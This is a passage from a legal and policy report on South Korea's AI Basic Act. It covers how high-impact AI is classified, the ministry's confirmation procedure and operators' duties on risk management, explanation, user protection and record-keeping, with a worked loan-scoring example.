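Lee Geun-woo doubts that a company could avoid the duties by putting an employee's name on each decision. If the employee just copies the AI's ranking, the name in the approval box is unlikely to show that the AI's effect was not significant. A screen that offers only an "approve" button may even count against the company, because it leaves a record that the review was a formality.

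That is the better reading, since a nominal reviewer does nothing to reduce the risk. But it is a lawyer's view of a non-binding guideline, and it needs evidence that may be hard to get. A company can use a job description to prove that its reviewers have the power to make changes, but an outsider would need the company's logs to show that they never use it.

Classifying the tool is harder for the vendor than for its customer, because the vendor has to do it before any employer has used the tool. The same tool could be high-impact at an employer whose recruiters are careless but not at one whose recruiters review the results properly. The vendor's safest course is to assume that some customers will follow the score. Otherwise, it needs to design the product to make that difficult or restrict by contract how customers use it.

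#### A circular rule

Article 34 requires human oversight of high-impact AI. If oversight also removes a system from that category, a company that provides it is no longer required to, and its duties to manage risks and explain results also end. The ministry could reply that this rewards companies for keeping people in control, which is the Act's aim, but human review does not replace all the other duties. For example, a rejected borrower may still want to know the main criteria behind a score, even if an employee looked at it.

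The filter works worst for AI that acts before anyone checks its work. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the same seminar that if people check an AI agent's work only after it finishes, the damage may already be done. Requiring approval at every step would remove much of the reason for using the agent. A right to correct the output later should therefore count for little in classification if the AI has already sent money or cut off power.

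### The ministry's estimate and its critics

The ministry has said that almost nothing beyond Level 4 self-driving vehicles qualifies as high-impact at present. On the international scale for driving automation, a Level 4 vehicle drives itself under set conditions without relying on a person to take over, whereas a Level 3 vehicle needs a driver who must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car closely fits the ministry's filter for high-impact AI because it has nobody to correct it in time.

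For the other nine areas, the estimate depends on how people use their AI systems. Under the guideline, very few hiring and lending tools would qualify if Korean recruiters and loan officers really examine the recommendations, but many would if they mostly follow the scores. The ministry's estimate is not a ruling on any of these products, and a vendor that relied on it would still have to show that its own system falls outside the definition.

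The ministry's other guidance makes the class look larger. The duties guideline opens by describing how organisations are introducing high-impact AI in medicine, finance, education and public administration, and its appendix includes a worked example for hiring. The example suggests that the ministry considers the duties relevant to more than cars, though it does not prove that hiring tools now on the market are high-impact.

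The ministry defends the rules as meant for future risks. As AI takes over more decisions, more systems will lose their human reviewer and count as high-impact without any change to the law. This is a reasonable way to write a statute, and it fits the "minimum regulation" approach that the International Trade Administration attributes to the ministry. It already burdens operators, though, because every operator must check its systems in advance, even if almost none of them turns out to be high-impact.

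Critics reply that the scope of high-impact regulation is too narrow to protect people from the AI they already face. Digital rights campaigners objected to the narrow scope within weeks of the Act's promulgation, in Chang, Lee and colleagues' *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (2025), which covers public administration, policing, education and welfare. Officials normally make the final decision in those fields, so a filter based on human review would have an especially large effect there.

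The dispute had hardened by the time the government announced the formal draft decree in November 2025. In *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, Lee Sangeun (2025) summed up the two sides for the newspaper Hankyung as "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness". These complaints are compatible, because a small class with an unclear boundary can protect few people and still cost many companies money as they work out whether they fall within it.

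Park objects to applying one set of duties to AI in every field. He argues that AI harms differ by field and are closely tied to each field's existing dangers, so such a law tends to overregulate and duplicate existing rules. The Korean list does put nuclear reactor controls and school grading in one class. The severity test reduces this problem by removing minor uses, but all the remaining systems have the same basic duties, regardless of how much harm their mistakes could cause.

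### Unclear cases

#### Insurance and investment

The words "such as" in the hiring and lending item leave its limits unclear. Lee Geun-woo thinks it could include AI that decides whether to insure someone. That is close to a loan decision, since a person either gets the contract or does not. In 김's report, Kang asked about a harder case, AI that sets the premium. A premium is an obligation, and a high enough price for health cover has the same effect as a refusal, though a slightly higher price for travel insurance does not. Insurance pricing could therefore pass the area test in general while many individual products fail the severity test.

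Kang also asked about AI that buys and sells shares automatically. The area test is the main obstacle to classifying these systems as high-impact, because a trading program evaluates markets and the Act refers to judgments about a person's rights and obligations, even though the customer may lose savings. A service that first assesses how much risk a customer can bear and then invests accordingly is closer to the Act's wording because it evaluates a person. Neither kind of provider could use the filter for human review to avoid high-impact status if the program trades without human approval.

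Kang proposed specifying which tasks the law covers so that companies can predict whether a service counts as high-impact, but did not argue that all these services should count. In the meantime, Kang said, some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers but may fall outside the Act. This is a sensible precaution, though each company decides what its group contains.

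#### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no single use, so it does not belong to any area until someone applies it in one. The definition therefore supports the Strategy Committee's view that such models are not in themselves high-impact. Under the duties guideline, a company that builds one into a high-impact system becomes a development operator because it has significantly changed the model's purpose.

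The guideline handles improvised uses less neatly. A recruiter can paste fifty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best five. The chatbot is then being used in the hiring area, although its provider neither designed nor sold it for that. The draft determination guideline took account of a system's intended purpose, which helps the provider. The ministry considers the recruiter's employer only a user, so there may be nobody with operator duties for a ranking used to decide who gets an interview.

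A bill by the lawmaker Kim Seong-won would regulate some models directly. 안 reports that it would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The bill's sponsors argue that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models. The bill would stop treating danger as dependent on use, at least for the most capable models.

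### AI that manages staff

The Act names hiring but doesn't mention decisions about people after they are hired. Lee Geun-woo believes that AI used for performance reviews and promotions could come under the same item, because such decisions also affect a person's rights. Kang lists personnel matters other than hiring among the open questions. The ministry's glossary in the duties guideline shortens the item to "hiring and loan screening", omitting the statute's "such as". A company that relied on the glossary could overlook a promotion tool, but the statute would prevail over the glossary.

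Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers introduced a bill in the summer of 2026 to expand the high-impact category. 안 reports that it would add AI that significantly influences decisions on job placement, work assignment and personnel management. It would protect both employees and people who provide labour without being employees, who could include delivery riders who get their jobs from an app. The sponsors cite excessive control over workers and risks to job security and working conditions.

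The wording refers to AI that significantly influences a decision, so it plainly includes systems that advise a human manager. A company could not avoid the high-impact category merely by having the manager make the final decision. The wording would also make it harder for the ministry to treat human review as a near-automatic reason to exclude systems in areas other than employment. The operator duties would still fall on the software vendor, not the employer.

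The EU's AI Act already lists systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or traits, monitor their performance, or help decide on promotion and dismissal. It also lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, which would answer part of Kang's question. Unlike Korea's list, the EU's includes migration, courts and elections, and it covers university as well as school education. The EU has its own exclusion for systems that do not materially influence a decision, but that exclusion is in the statute and never applies to listed systems that profile individuals. A tool that ranks job applicants by their personal characteristics therefore stays in the EU's high-risk class even if a recruiter reviews every result.

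### Demands for a clearer test

By late September 2026, eight months after the Act took effect, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries from companies, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) in the newspaper Electronic Times. Of these, 117 concerned whether a system was high-impact, second only to the 212 about transparency. These 117 queries show that the test is hard to apply. They are not evidence that many systems meet it, because companies with obviously harmless products and those that have already accepted the duties have little reason to ask.

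Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that people can judge "significant impact" differently depending on their point of view. Seon wants the criteria in the Act or a binding decree rather than a ministerial notice, so that companies could rely on them. 조 also reports calls to clarify what an AI system is before deciding which ones are high-impact.

서울신문 reported that the guideline revision that began in September should also clarify the duties to manage risks and protect users. But no guideline can settle whether human review takes a system out of the statutory definition. The Assembly could settle this by specifying in Article 2 how much influence an AI system may have before the duties apply.

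## How an operator checks a system and asks the ministry to confirm

Article 33(1) currently requires an AI business operator to review whether its AI is high-impact before providing it, or before providing a product or service that uses it. This review is compulsory even for an operator whose product obviously has nothing to do with the ten listed areas. If necessary, the operator may then ask the science minister to confirm whether the AI is high-impact.

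The ministry began accepting confirmation requests online on the day the Act took effect and, in its notice, told businesses to apply only if they still needed confirmation after reviewing the system themselves, according to Lee Geun-woo.

### The advance review

Article 33 prescribes no form for the review. Lee advises a company to list all its AI systems, compare each one with the ten areas, and judge severity for those that match. It should keep a record even when it concludes that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise it cannot prove that it carried out the review. The record should show which system the company compared with which area, and why it thought the effect was not significant. A version number and a description of the expected customers would also help, since both can change after the product goes on sale.

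Operators of high-impact AI must keep documents on their safety measures for five years, according to a client note that Shin & Kim published when the Act took effect. That rule does not obviously cover a review in which an operator concludes that its system is not high-impact. The operator would be wise to keep such a review for at least five years too, because it may have no other compliance documents to show an investigator.

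At the November 2026 seminar that 김 reported on, Kang Ji-won urged companies to check risks from the planning stage and to connect responsibilities scattered across departments, instead of relying on a legal review just before launch. At that point it may be too late to redesign a product so that a person makes the decision. Lawyers also cannot do the review alone, because engineers know what data the model was trained on and sales staff know what customers plan to do with it.

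A company that is unsure can get free advice from the support desk that the ministry runs with specialist agencies. The desk does not decide whether a system is high-impact, so its advice does not replace the company's own review or the ministry's confirmation.

### Making a request

Only an AI business operator can ask the ministry for confirmation. The ministry treats a bank that buys a scoring tool as a user, so the bank has to rely on the vendor to ask. Lee therefore advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's conclusion and the documents behind it. Rejected loan applicants cannot ask for confirmation either. If a foreign operator was required to appoint a local representative, the representative handles the request.

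Under Article 25 of the decree, the operator applies online and attaches supporting documents, including overviews of the product or service and of the training data. Baker Botts noted that the draft determination guideline came with a template for the request. An operator would do well to also attach its own review, since the ministry expects operators to have already reached a view.

The ministry normally has 30 days to reply and can extend this once by another 30, so an operator should allow about two months. Asia Business Daily reported the basic 30-day limit when the ministry announced the formal draft decree in November 2025. Article 33 does not forbid an operator from starting to sell the system while it waits. But if it does so and the ministry decides the system is high-impact, the operator will have been selling it without the required measures.

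The minister must answer a request and may set up an expert committee, which can advise but not decide. Article 33 leaves the procedural details to the decree and does not itself require the minister to consult other ministries, although sector regulators often know the listed areas better. The Financial Services Commission, for example, introduced a system for verifying AI credit-scoring models in April 2023, almost three years before the Act took effect.

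CCIA (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, listed the process for deciding which systems are high-impact among its serious concerns about the September draft. In December the ministry named the confirmation procedure as one of five issues that had drawn significant comment, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). The ministry promised only minor changes to the decree and said it would try to address other points in the notices and guidelines.

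### Challenging the answer

Baker Botts expected the courts to make the final decision on disputed classifications. Article 33 creates no special appeal, but general administrative law provides two ways to challenge a decision. Under the General Act on Public Administration, a person can object to the agency within 30 days of learning of a "disposition", an official act that directly affects someone's rights or duties. The Administrative Litigation Act allows 90 days to sue.

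Both routes depend on whether a confirmation is a disposition. The ministry could argue that it is not, because a system's high-impact status comes from Article 2, regardless of the ministry's letter. An operator could reply that its duties to prepare risk plans and assign people to oversee the system depend in practice on the letter. The operator could add that it should not have to break the law and wait for an order before a court will hear its case. The operator has the better argument, because the Act makes confirmation a formal step that the minister must complete on request.

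A favourable answer gives an operator some protection. The General Act requires agencies to respect people's reasonable trust in what they have decided, so the ministry would find it hard to penalise an operator that had relied on its letter. The protection covers only the system the operator described, and it would not stop a court from disagreeing with the ministry if a rejected borrower sued.

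### If the operator gets it wrong

An operator's duties depend on what its system is, regardless of what the operator believed. An operator that wrongly concludes its system is not high-impact will probably have none of the measures that Article 34 requires, and may also have failed to give users the advance notice about the AI that Article 31 requires.

The Act sets no fine for the mistake itself. The law firm Cooley lists fines for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. For most vendors, the corrective order is the greater risk. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, notes that under Article 40(3) the minister may order an operator to stop providing high-impact AI until the missing measures are in place. A vendor whose customers rely on its product every day could lose far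 more from such an order than from a fine. A careful record would show that the operator did the review and help it argue for time to correct the problem, though it would not excuse the breach.

The EU's AI Act also requires providers who consider a listed system not high-risk to document their reasons before selling it, but it gives them no comparable right to an advance ruling from the regulator. A vendor could not claim that a tool that scores individual borrowers is not high-risk, because the tool profiles people.

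### When a system changes

Article 33 requires an operator to review AI before providing it but does not mention later updates. The sensible reading is that the operator must repeat the review whenever a change could affect the result of the area or severity test. Adding a function that automatically rejects applicants would therefore require a new review, but correcting a display error would not. Retraining a model on new data is less clear, because the model's purpose stays the same but its errors may affect different people.

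At the November seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa wanted lawmakers to consider who should be responsible if a model works properly when the vendor supplies it but develops a defect through later training or updates. A vendor whose model keeps learning from customers' data would be safer with a fixed schedule of reviews than with a single review at launch.

A review can also become outdated when the system has not changed, because the ministry is revising its guidelines on confirmation and on operator duties. The ministry aims to finish the revision in January 2027 and publish the guidelines by the middle of the year at the latest, 서울신문 reported. Operators that relied on the current treatment of human review will need to check their conclusions against the new text.

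### Example: a loan-scoring tool

Suppose a vendor has trained a model on past loans to predict whether an applicant will repay. It plans to sell the model to banks but does not yet know exactly how each bank will use the score. The vendor should ask the following questions.

| Question | Evidence to gather | Answer for this tool |
|---|---|---|
| Do we provide AI to others? | Description of the model, draft sales contract | Yes, so the vendor is an operator |
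| Is the use in a listed area? | Product specification, types of loan | Yes for personal loans, which the Act names; less clear for loans to companies |
| What happens if a score is wrong? | Error rates for different groups of borrowers, tests of malfunctions | Someone who would have repaid may lose a home loan |
| How many people could this affect? | Banks' forecasts of applications | Possibly many thousands a year |
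| Does a person really decide? | Banks' approval procedures, screen designs, records from a trial | Depends on the bank |

The second answer is less certain for company loans because the Act refers to judgments about the rights and obligations of individuals. A tool that scores sole traders is probably inside the area, since the borrower is a person, but one that scores only large companies probably isn't.

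The vendor may already have some of this evidence. The Financial Services Commission (FSC, 2023) says its system examines whether credit bureaus manage credit data in a way that suits AI and chose their algorithms and variables reasonably. Documents the vendor prepared for such a check could support the overview of training data and the analysis of errors, but they would contain little about how far bank staff follow the score.

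#### How the banks use the score

If the vendor's first customer rejects every applicant below a certain score and no staff member looks at the file, the tool is high-impact on almost any reading of the law. The law names loan screening, a refusal can do serious harm, and nobody can correct a mistake before it takes effect. The vendor doesn't need to ask the ministry and should spend the time preparing the Article 34 measures.

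At another bank, loan officers read every file, consider the score as one item among several, and make the final decision. Under the current guideline, the tool would usually not be high-impact there, provided the officers actually use their own judgment. The vendor can test this in a trial by comparing officers' decisions before and after they see the score. If they change 10 decisions out of 500, the score has little influence. If they change 150, almost a third, the vendor should not rely on the officers' signatures to show that the tool isn't high-impact.

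Many banks might prefer to automate some decisions and leave the rest to staff. Out of 10,000 applications, a bank could automatically approve the 5,000 with the highest scores and reject the 2,000 with the lowest, then have staff decide the remaining 3,000. The vendor should still treat the tool as high-impact, because it would reject 2,000 people on its own even though staff decide thousands of other cases.

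#### Whether to ask for confirmation

If the vendor sells the same product to all these banks, it should prepare for the most automated use. It could instead offer a separate version that cannot reject anyone automatically, and require by contract that a loan officer examine each file. This is the version worth sending to the ministry, because the answer depends on how much weight the ministry gives to human review.

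The request should describe the version exactly and include the trial results, even unfavourable ones, because an answer based on an incomplete description would give the vendor little protection. For a launch on 1 June 2027, the vendor would need to apply by the start of April to allow for an extension. Applying earlier would be safer, because the vendor would still need time to put the Article 34 measures in place if the ministry found the tool to be high-impact. The vendor would also have to watch for the revised guidelines, which could appear while the request is pending.

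If the ministry confirms that the version is not high-impact, the vendor can sell it without the operator duties and should keep the ministry's answer with its own review. The contract should require banks to report any change in how they use the score. If a bank later stops reading the files of low-scoring applicants, the ministry's answer no longer matches the facts, and the vendor must reassess whether the version is high-impact. If the ministry finds that the version is high-impact, the vendor can comply, redesign the tool or challenge the decision.

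This might not apply to a bank that builds the same model for itself, because the bank might not be an operator.

### Use of the procedure so far

조 reported that the support desk had received 461 queries by late September 2026, and that a quarter of them (117, or about 15 a month) were about high-impact status. These figures cover advice, not formal requests, and don't include how many confirmations were requested or granted. It is unclear whether companies that remain unsure ask for a confirmation or rely on their own reviews. A company that expects an unfavourable answer may prefer not to ask and to keep its own arguable view, especially while the grace period makes an investigation unlikely.

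Staffing may become a problem if more operators ask for confirmation. 최 (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*, reported on an October parliamentary audit of the National Information Society Agency, which drafted the determination guideline. All eight employees who worked on high-impact AI also had other jobs, and the agency's plan put the share of this work at about 30 percent. If that means 30 percent of each person's time, the agency had the equivalent of about 2.4 full-time staff on it. The lawmaker Kim Seon-min, who obtained the figures, called for a dedicated team with specialist staff, and the agency's head said it would consider hiring more people.

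## Risk management, explanation, user protection and record-keeping

An operator that concludes its own system is high-impact can start on the measures in Article 34 without asking the ministry for confirmation. Article 34(1) lists six:

- a risk management plan
- a plan for explaining the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, to the extent technically feasible
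- a plan for protecting users
- human management and oversight
- documents that show what the operator did to make the system safe and trustworthy
- any further measure that the Strategy Committee decides on for the same purpose

Operators must write the plans and carry them out. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a business to correct them, according to *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, an overview by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

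### Binding measures, optional details

The Act and the decree bind operators but give little detail on what the plans should contain. Article 27 of the decree deals mainly with publication, record-keeping and when one operator can rely on another's work. Its only indication of content is in the publication rule, which implies that a risk management plan covers policy and organisation.

Articles 4 to 8 of the ministerial notice set out what these duties involve. The duties guideline reproduces those articles and divides them into 23 items. The notice uses "must" for each measure, although Article 34(2) of the Act only allows the minister to recommend that operators comply. The guideline is not binding either, and it mixes "must", "must endeavour to" and "may". The ministry released the guideline on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information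 and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations*.

An operator is therefore probably not in breach just because its plan departs from the notice. The ministry would have to argue that the document is too thin to count as a plan, and it would probably judge that against the notice. Following the notice is the safest course, though Article 34 does not guarantee that doing so is a defence. An operator that prefers an international standard should record how that standard covers the same points.

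The ministry cannot turn its recommendations into duties just by rewriting the notice. According to the guideline, a new duty would need a decision by the Strategy Committee under the sixth measure. Such a decision looks unlikely for now, because the committee has told the ministry to relieve utilization operators of some existing duties.

The details may also change soon. In August 2026, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), which represents the global software industry, asked the ministry to delay a separate notice on safety duties for the largest systems until it had finished revising the Act. The same reasoning applies to the notice on high-impact AI, because an amendment that redefined operators and users would make much of it outdated.

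### Who does what

The duties guideline assigns each item to development operators, utilization operators or both.

| Measure | Item | Development operator | Utilization operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk management plan | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management | Identifying risks | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management | Analysing and evaluating risks | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management | Treating risks | Yes | Yes |
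| Risk management | Improving the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management | Responsible team or person | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management | Providing information | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management | Working with other departments | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | Transparency and explainability | Yes | No |
| Explanation | Overview of training data | Yes | No |
| Explanation | Content of the explanation plan | No | Yes |
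| Explanation | Carrying out the explanation plan | No | Yes |
| User protection | Collecting and managing data | Yes | Yes |
| User protection | Safe design and development | Yes | No |
| User protection | Testing and evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| User protection | Monitoring and response | Yes | Yes |
| User protection | Collecting and using feedback | Yes | Yes |
| User protection | Protecting users' rights | No | Yes |
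| Human oversight | Four items | Yes | Yes |
| Records | Preparing and keeping documents | Yes | Yes |

Park's table lists the item on users' rights under development operators, but his text lists it under utilization operators. The text is right, because the guideline assigns the item to utilization operators alone, as do Eichen's English tables. Seventeen items therefore apply to both kinds of operator, three apply only to development operators, and three apply only to utilization operators. Company B, the startup that resells a hiring tool, has 20 items to complete, one more than Park's table implies.

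Before the ministry settled the rules, technology companies complained that nobody could tell these roles apart. In its 2025 comments on the draft decree, CCIA asked for a clear line between developers that build a system and deployers that integrate it into a service. The guideline partly draws this line by often giving operators different tasks under the same item. For monitoring, the developer builds the technical means to detect problems, and the utilization operator sets limits to prevent use beyond the system's designed functions.

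#### Relying on the developer's work

Under Article 27(3) of the decree, a utilization operator that makes no significant change to the system's functions counts as having carried out the first three measures to the same extent as its supplier. Fifteen of Company B's 20 items belong to those measures. Its supplier, Company A, may have skipped the three items meant only for utilization operators, in which case B can rely on A's work for 12 at most. B has to complete the other eight itself, including everything on human oversight and records.

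Under Eichen's narrow reading of this relief, B must work A's measures into its own procedures and add to them where B's use of the system creates new risks. The decree is more lenient because it simply treats B as having acted, but the guideline also refers to B adopting A's plan as its own. A short document that formally adopts A's measures and lists any gaps would satisfy either reading.

B also needs evidence that A did the work. The decree lets a utilization operator ask the developer for the material it needs, but the developer only has to make efforts to cooperate. A contract signed before the sale would give B a firmer right to the documents.

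### Risk management

In the duties guideline, "risk" means how likely AI is to harm someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and how serious that harm could be. This definition therefore excludes an operator's own financial losses. The risk management plan must cover the system from development to retirement, and under the notice, operators should review the plan regularly and keep a history of changes.

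#### From identification to treatment

The developer should look for risks that arise from design, data, training and testing. For example, the vendor of a loan-scoring tool might find in testing that its model gives low scores to people with seasonal incomes, even when they repay reliably. A utilization operator should look for risks in actual use, such as a bank applying the score to mortgages when the vendor trained the model on small personal loans. The operator should keep its list of risks up to date using complaints, accident reports and repair records.

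Both operators then set criteria for how serious and how frequent each risk is. They should also identify who gains from the system and who bears its risks. In this case, the bank gets faster decisions while seasonal workers bear the errors. An average error rate for all borrowers could hide this.

The guideline suggests scoring risks with a method that the Telecommunications Technology Association published in 2024 for general-purpose AI. The operator scores each risk from one to three on how far the system departs from its goals and from human values, when the harm would appear, and how widely it would spread, then multiplies the three scores for a total between 1 and 27. The method suits a chatbot with millions of users better than it suits many high-impact systems. If harm to individuals scores one point for spread, as the order of the scale suggests, software that could give a patient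 a fatal dose of insulin cannot score more than 9.

The guideline offers four ways to treat a risk:

- **Eliminate it.** The vendor could stop offering scores for people with seasonal incomes.
- **Mitigate it.** It could retrain the model on more of their repayment records.
- **Monitor it.** It could track refusals after launch. The guideline also puts sharing a risk through contracts or insurance under this heading.
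- **Accept it.** This is only for minor risks.

The operator then checks whether the treatment worked and tries to reduce any remaining risk to an acceptable level. The guideline lets operators decide what is acceptable, so two vendors with the same error rate could reach opposite conclusions and both have a complete plan.

Some of the guideline's examples are of little use to such a vendor. To illustrate a risk management plan, it describes the responsible scaling policies promoted by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. Under these policies, a developer commits to pausing if a model's dangerous abilities outgrow its safeguards. The guideline's sample list of risks comes from the OECD's work on generative AI and includes energy use and changes in the job market, which would be of little help to a bank's supplier dealing with unfair refusals.

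#### The responsible team

An operator must set up a team for AI risks or name someone to handle them, ideally drawing on technical, legal and ethical expertise. Small operators can give the job to existing staff. The guideline's item on this duty requires the team to be separate from planning and development, but its list of common questions only recommends separation. A startup with four engineers may be unable to separate the roles fully, and an outside reviewer might be the nearest substitute.

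Under the guideline, operators "above a certain size" should also show objectivity through either an independent internal assessment or certification by an outside body, whichever they choose. According to Park, the Business Software Alliance asked the government in October 2025 not to make outside certification compulsory. The guideline's examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM, which are far larger than most companies selling hiring software in Korea.

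#### Information along the supply chain

Developers should tell utilization operators how the system works, what data it uses, what its limits are and what to do if it malfunctions. They should also pass on security updates and a history of improvements. Utilization operators should then tell users what the AI does, how far people are involved, how its decisions affect their rights and how to object.

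Under the guideline, operators should "endeavour" to provide most of this. That is a weak basis for the relief in Article 27(3), which helps a reseller only if it can find out what the developer did. If the loan-scoring vendor knows about the problem with seasonal incomes but does not disclose it, a reseller is unlikely to discover it before the banks do.

### Explanation

Developers document how the model works, its limits and its training data, and utilization operators turn this material into explanations users can understand. Utilization operators also decide what to explain, name a department that takes requests, and publish the procedure or give it to users in writing.

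#### What is technically feasible

Many AI models do not produce a readable list of reasons. Developers can use tools such as Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a result, but these do not give the model's full reasoning. The duties guideline therefore does not require operators to explain every basis for a decision. It also accepts alternatives when a developer cannot build in a technical means of explanation.

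The amount of detail in an explanation depends on what is at stake. For results that substantially affect someone's rights, the guideline suggests explaining each decision, for example with standard reason codes or a list of factors. For minor outputs, a general account of the system is enough. An operator would need to give the specific factors behind a loan refusal, such as high existing debt, but could explain a routine reminder to update an address in general terms.

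The guideline allows more leeway than the Act in one respect. Article 34 limits the explanation plan to what is technically feasible, but under the guideline, developers should write clear explanations as far as their technology and staffing allow. A developer could therefore cite a lack of staff as a reason for a poor explanation, an excuse the Act does not mention.

#### Training data

The developer's overview of its training data should cover the data's format and amount, why and how the developer collected it, and how the developer prepared it for training. The guideline's form also has space for each category's share of the data and the reasons for using synthetic data.

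The developer has to share little of this with the user. Under the guideline, the overview is an internal record, and the developer decides what to pass on. This is hard to reconcile with Article 34, which requires the explanation plan to cover the overview. Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding some details, but a bank needs to know whether a model's data included many young borrowers to judge whether the model suits its customers.

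A worked example in the guideline has the same weakness. A user of a fictional system that reads chest X-rays asks whether its data could be biased against some groups. The procedure is for staff to look up the data's composition by race, sex and age. The sample answer is that the system learned from hundreds of thousands of records and that some groups may be less well represented. It includes no figures for any group, so a doctor would not know which patients' results to double-check.

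The guideline also gives 60 days from a written request as an example deadline. That might be acceptable for a general question about how a system works, but a hospital treating a patient needs an answer much sooner.

#### A reactor and a loan

Park objects that explanation means different things in different fields. For AI that affects people's rights, such as a loan tool, the useful information is how it reaches decisions. For AI that affects physical safety, such as a reactor control system, the useful information is which safety standards the system meets, how the developer tested it and what has gone wrong in use.

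The wording of Article 34 fits the loan much better than the cooling pump. A plant operator gains little from learning the main criteria behind one adjustment to the pump if it does not know how the system behaves when a sensor fails. The notice partly addresses this problem by letting AI business operators decide what users need to know, so a reactor vendor could provide test reports as its explanation.

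The guideline calls for test results and monitoring logs under user protection, but it does not require the vendor to include them in its explanation. Park's objection is therefore a sound criticism of the drafting, though a sensible vendor can work around the problem. The greater danger is that a less careful vendor could describe its algorithm, complete every explanation item and still leave out the test results that matter most.

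### User protection

The notice divides user protection into a development stage and an operation stage. During development, operators should collect data lawfully, design the system to withstand attacks and test it against the risks they have identified. While the system is in use, they should watch for problems, respond to feedback and provide for compensation if users suffer harm.

The "user" is often a business customer, such as an employer or a bank. In those cases, the duties guideline recommends that operators also plan for affected persons. If the AI affects users directly, operators must involve them in testing.

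#### Before launch

Developers should build systems that stop safely or keep only essential functions running when something fails. For example, a water treatment system might fall back on a fixed, safe chlorine dose if its sensors sent impossible readings. Developers should also make systems robust, so that the systems keep working as intended under interference or extreme conditions.

Tests should cover rare situations as well as ordinary ones. In Eichen's reading, a utilization operator should test the system where it will be used. That is difficult for a reseller like Company B, which may have no customers yet. A trial with its first customer would be more informative than repeating the developer's laboratory tests.

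#### Monitoring, feedback and redress

Utilization operators should offer users at least one way to report problems, and the guideline encourages channels that older and disabled people can use easily. Developers should help resolve these problems and address signs of serious danger before minor requests. For example, if three banks report that the loan-scoring tool has suddenly begun refusing most self-employed applicants, the developer should address that before a request for a new screen layout.

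Users should also be able to stop using the system, object to its decisions and ask for explanations. Under the guideline, when a user objects, a human expert should review the decision or the operator should explain it from the system's logs. In the loan example, the bank can use this procedure, but the applicant has to rely on other laws.

The notice calls for operators to set up a way of compensating users for harm, but the guideline calls only for utilization operators to make efforts to introduce one. The guideline's example of good user protection is an odd choice, and adds to the impression that the ministry expects little on compensation. It summarises Anthropic's policies and terms for its Claude models, including a clause that protects the company from its users by providing the service "as is" and limiting the company's liability.

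### Records and publication

Operators must keep documentary evidence of their measures for five years, on paper or electronically. The notice calls this record a "safety and trust document". It can be a single file, and the duties guideline lets companies refer to existing internal documents instead of copying them. A vendor that already keeps test reports and a risk register can therefore build the record largely from those.

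The decree's retention clause gives no starting date for the five years, which could matter for systems used longer than that. If a bank uses a scoring model for eight years and the vendor counts from the first tests, the vendor could discard the test records three years before the bank stops using the model. Counting from the last day the vendor provides the system would be safer, since a complaint may concern an early design choice.

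Operators must also publish some information on their website or display it at their premises. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists four things:

- the main points of the risk management plan
- the main points of the explanation plan
- the user protection measures
- the names and contact details of the people who oversee the AI

The decree requires operators to publish only the main points of their risk management and explanation plans, but it sets no such limit on user protection, so they should publish that plan in full. They can leave out trade secrets. The guideline advises them to focus on how they manage risks and protect users' rights, and to say less about technical specifications. A job applicant who finds the page may therefore learn whom to contact without finding out how often the tool makes mistakes.

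According to Eichen, the operator keeps the full record unless the ministry asks for it. Operators of the largest systems, by contrast, must send the ministry the results of their safety work and report serious accidents. Baker Botts describes accident reports when discussing high-impact AI, but the notice's articles on high-impact AI do not require them. The ministry could therefore learn about a dangerous fault in a hiring or lending tool from the press before hearing from the operator.

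### What the ministry borrowed

The duties guideline lists three main sources: a Korean guide to trustworthy AI development, the EU's AI Act, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Telecommunications Technology Association wrote the Korean guide and also drafted the duties guideline. The NIST framework is voluntary and groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

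The guideline matches each measure with provisions from these sources. Its steps for identifying, evaluating and treating risks follow NIST's framework and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act. The record-keeping items draw on the EU's rules for technical documentation and logs. The ministry chose NIST's framework partly because it works in any industry and adapts to different organisations. This flexibility suits a notice that the minister can only recommend.

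Park finds that the risk management items correspond reasonably well to NIST's framework, but that the items on explanation and user protection differ substantially, mainly because they protect users. For instance, the guideline cites Article 86 of the EU's Act as a source for protecting users' rights, but that article entitles people affected by certain decisions to an explanation. In the hiring example, the article would help the job applicant, whereas the Korean item based on it helps the employer. A company that already complies with the EU's Act can reuse much of its risk documentation in Korea, but it should expect to write the user protection plan separately.

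#### The same items for every use

Park also objects that the items set out broad procedures but no measures tailored to particular uses. In the guideline, the ministry answers that operators should adapt each step to the field, how people use the system and the type of AI. It also lets operators match their risk teams to their own size.

That is a fair defence of the procedure, since any operator needs to know what could go wrong and who is responsible. But the procedure does not specify how safe a system has to be. Its items set no maximum error for a machine that doses chlorine and include no test of whether a hiring tool treats men and women equally, so an operator could complete all of them conscientiously and still sell a poor system.

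Detailed technical standards for each field would address this better than a longer general checklist. Park lists sectors in which operators who comply with other laws are exempt from some or all of the duties. Hiring is not on that list, so vendors of hiring tools depend more than most on the general checklist items.

### Developers of open models

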